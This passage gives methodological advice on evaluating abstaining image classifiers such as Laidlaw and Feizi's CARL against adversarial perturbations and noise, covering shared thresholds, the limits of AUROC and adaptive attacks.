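Laidlaw and Feizi measured CARL's wrong answers on altered real images and its abstentions on unaltered noise. An experimenter could also test CARL on altered noise by searching for small changes to each noise image that make some class score higher than the "abstain" output.

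All four tests should use the same threshold, because a deployed system has only one. The AUROC allows a different threshold for every comparison, so a detector could have a high AUROC against both noise and new classes even if no single threshold works well for both.

The tests should use an attacker who knows about the whole system. If a separate detector screens the inputs, an attack that aims for a wrong answer has to fool both the detector and the classifier with the same change. The experimenter should then compare the system's robust accuracy on real images with that of the best known classifier at half the perturbation distance. If the system's accuracy is far higher, a weak attack is a more likely explanation than a breakthrough.
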